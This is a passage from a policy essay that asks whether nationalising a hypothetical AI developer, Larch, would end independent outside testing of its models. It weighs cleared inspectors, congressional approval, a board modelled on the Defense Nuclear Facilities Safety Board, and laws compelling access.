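Nationalisation would remove some obstacles to scrutiny. Larch would no longer need to please investors or beat a rival to market, so it would have less reason to rush tests or hide bad results. It couldn't plausibly refuse its owner's inspectors by claiming they might leak trade secrets to a competitor. Elected politicians would also answer for its conduct.

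The case against is that outside evaluation would end altogether:

1. The state would probably take over Larch because its models mattered to national security.
2. It would therefore classify what the models can do.
3. Only people with security clearances could test them, and the state would decide who got one.
4. Officials would take the blame for Larch's failures, so they would have a reason to keep bad findings secret.
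5. Nobody outside the state could then both test the models and report the results.

The first step is the easiest to doubt, because a government might nationalise a developer to share its profits or slow it down. The argument is much stronger if military rivalry prompts the takeover. Larch's evaluator might have 12 staff, four of them foreign citizens. If six of the other eight got clearances, half the team could continue testing but couldn't tell the other half what they found. Someone who reveals a classified danger can go to prison, a harsher penalty than the dismissal and lawsuit a private employee risks.

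Outsiders might not know when to ask for a test, because pre-release evaluation is tied to a release, and a state-owned developer could use a model inside the government for years without selling it. To cover such a model, a law on testing would have to apply from the model's first serious use rather than from its release.

#### Cleared inspectors

Classifying a model doesn't by itself exclude independent testers, since outsiders can hold clearances. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres assess the government's classified standards for AI models. Its candidates include MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities, technical staff and Pentagon contracts. They don't depend on AI developers for money, so they have no stake in how the government classifies a model.

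That last advantage would disappear if the government owned the developer, because the same government would be paying the inspectors. The government can also revoke clearances and fire oversight officials inside its agencies. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct in federal agencies. Cleared inspectors could still learn more about a model than METR can through an API, but the public might never hear what they found.

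#### Oversight by legislators

Members of Congress can hear classified evidence and cut an agency's funding, and the president can't dismiss them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes forbidding certain government uses of AI by default and requiring Congress to pass a law to allow each major deployment. Legislators could then refuse to vote until they had seen an independent evaluation.

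Congress works slowly, however, and depends on the executive for much of its information. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its report on the CIA's detention and interrogation programme in December 2012. The public got a redacted summary two years later, and the full report is still classified. After a similar delay, an AI model could be several generations out of date. In a smaller example, Congress began asking about CAISI's lack of publications in August, and the Associated Press found in November that the centre still wasn't publishing.

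#### The safety board for nuclear weapons sites

The best counterexample is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Congress created it in 1988, after years of safety problems at weapons plants that the Energy Department supervised itself. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can belong to one party. The board has its own technical staff, including some stationed permanently at the sites. It sends recommendations to the Energy Secretary, who must publicly accept or reject each one, and it publishes regular reports on conditions at individual sites.

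The fifth step of the argument is therefore too strong. For more than three decades, people outside the Energy Department have inspected some of the country's most secret facilities and told the public about problems there. A board of similar outsiders could station inspectors at Larch, check whether the weights in use were the ones tested, and report that a safeguard had failed without explaining how to defeat it.

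The board can't order a plant to close. Its remit also excludes the safety of the weapons themselves, so it mainly examines the buildings, processes and materials around them. An AI board with the same design might inspect Larch's computer security but never examine what its most dangerous model could do, which is the main question in pre-release evaluation.

In 2018, the Energy Department issued an order that narrowed the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's access to sites, staff and documents. The board, which oversees safety at the department's defense nuclear facilities, objected, and Congress strengthened its legal right of access the following year. METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, would have no comparable remedy if Anthropic denied it access, but the board's remedy worked only because Congress was willing to act.

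Foreign evaluators would have the most difficulty getting access to a nationalised Larch, since an American board would be unlikely to have British members. Secrecy wouldn't necessarily exclude them, because the United States and Britain could sign an agreement on AI models like the 1958 one under which they have exchanged information about nuclear weapons. UK AISI could then continue testing, though it would probably have to keep most of its findings secret.

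### Compulsory access

A government can compel access without owning the developer. The June directive led Anthropic to withdraw two products the day it arrived, and a legislature could similarly require developers to provide a helpful-only variant or allow four weeks of testing. In response to the directive, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. In October, Trump's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

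Compulsory access for the government wouldn't automatically help anyone else. An agency could compel Larch to hand over its model, test it thoroughly and classify the result, leaving outsiders with no new information. A law meant to support outside scrutiny would also have to specify who besides the government may test the model, and protect their right to publish at least a conclusion.

It would need to be a law, too, because presidents can easily undo each other's orders. In October 2023, President Biden used emergency production powers to require developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025.
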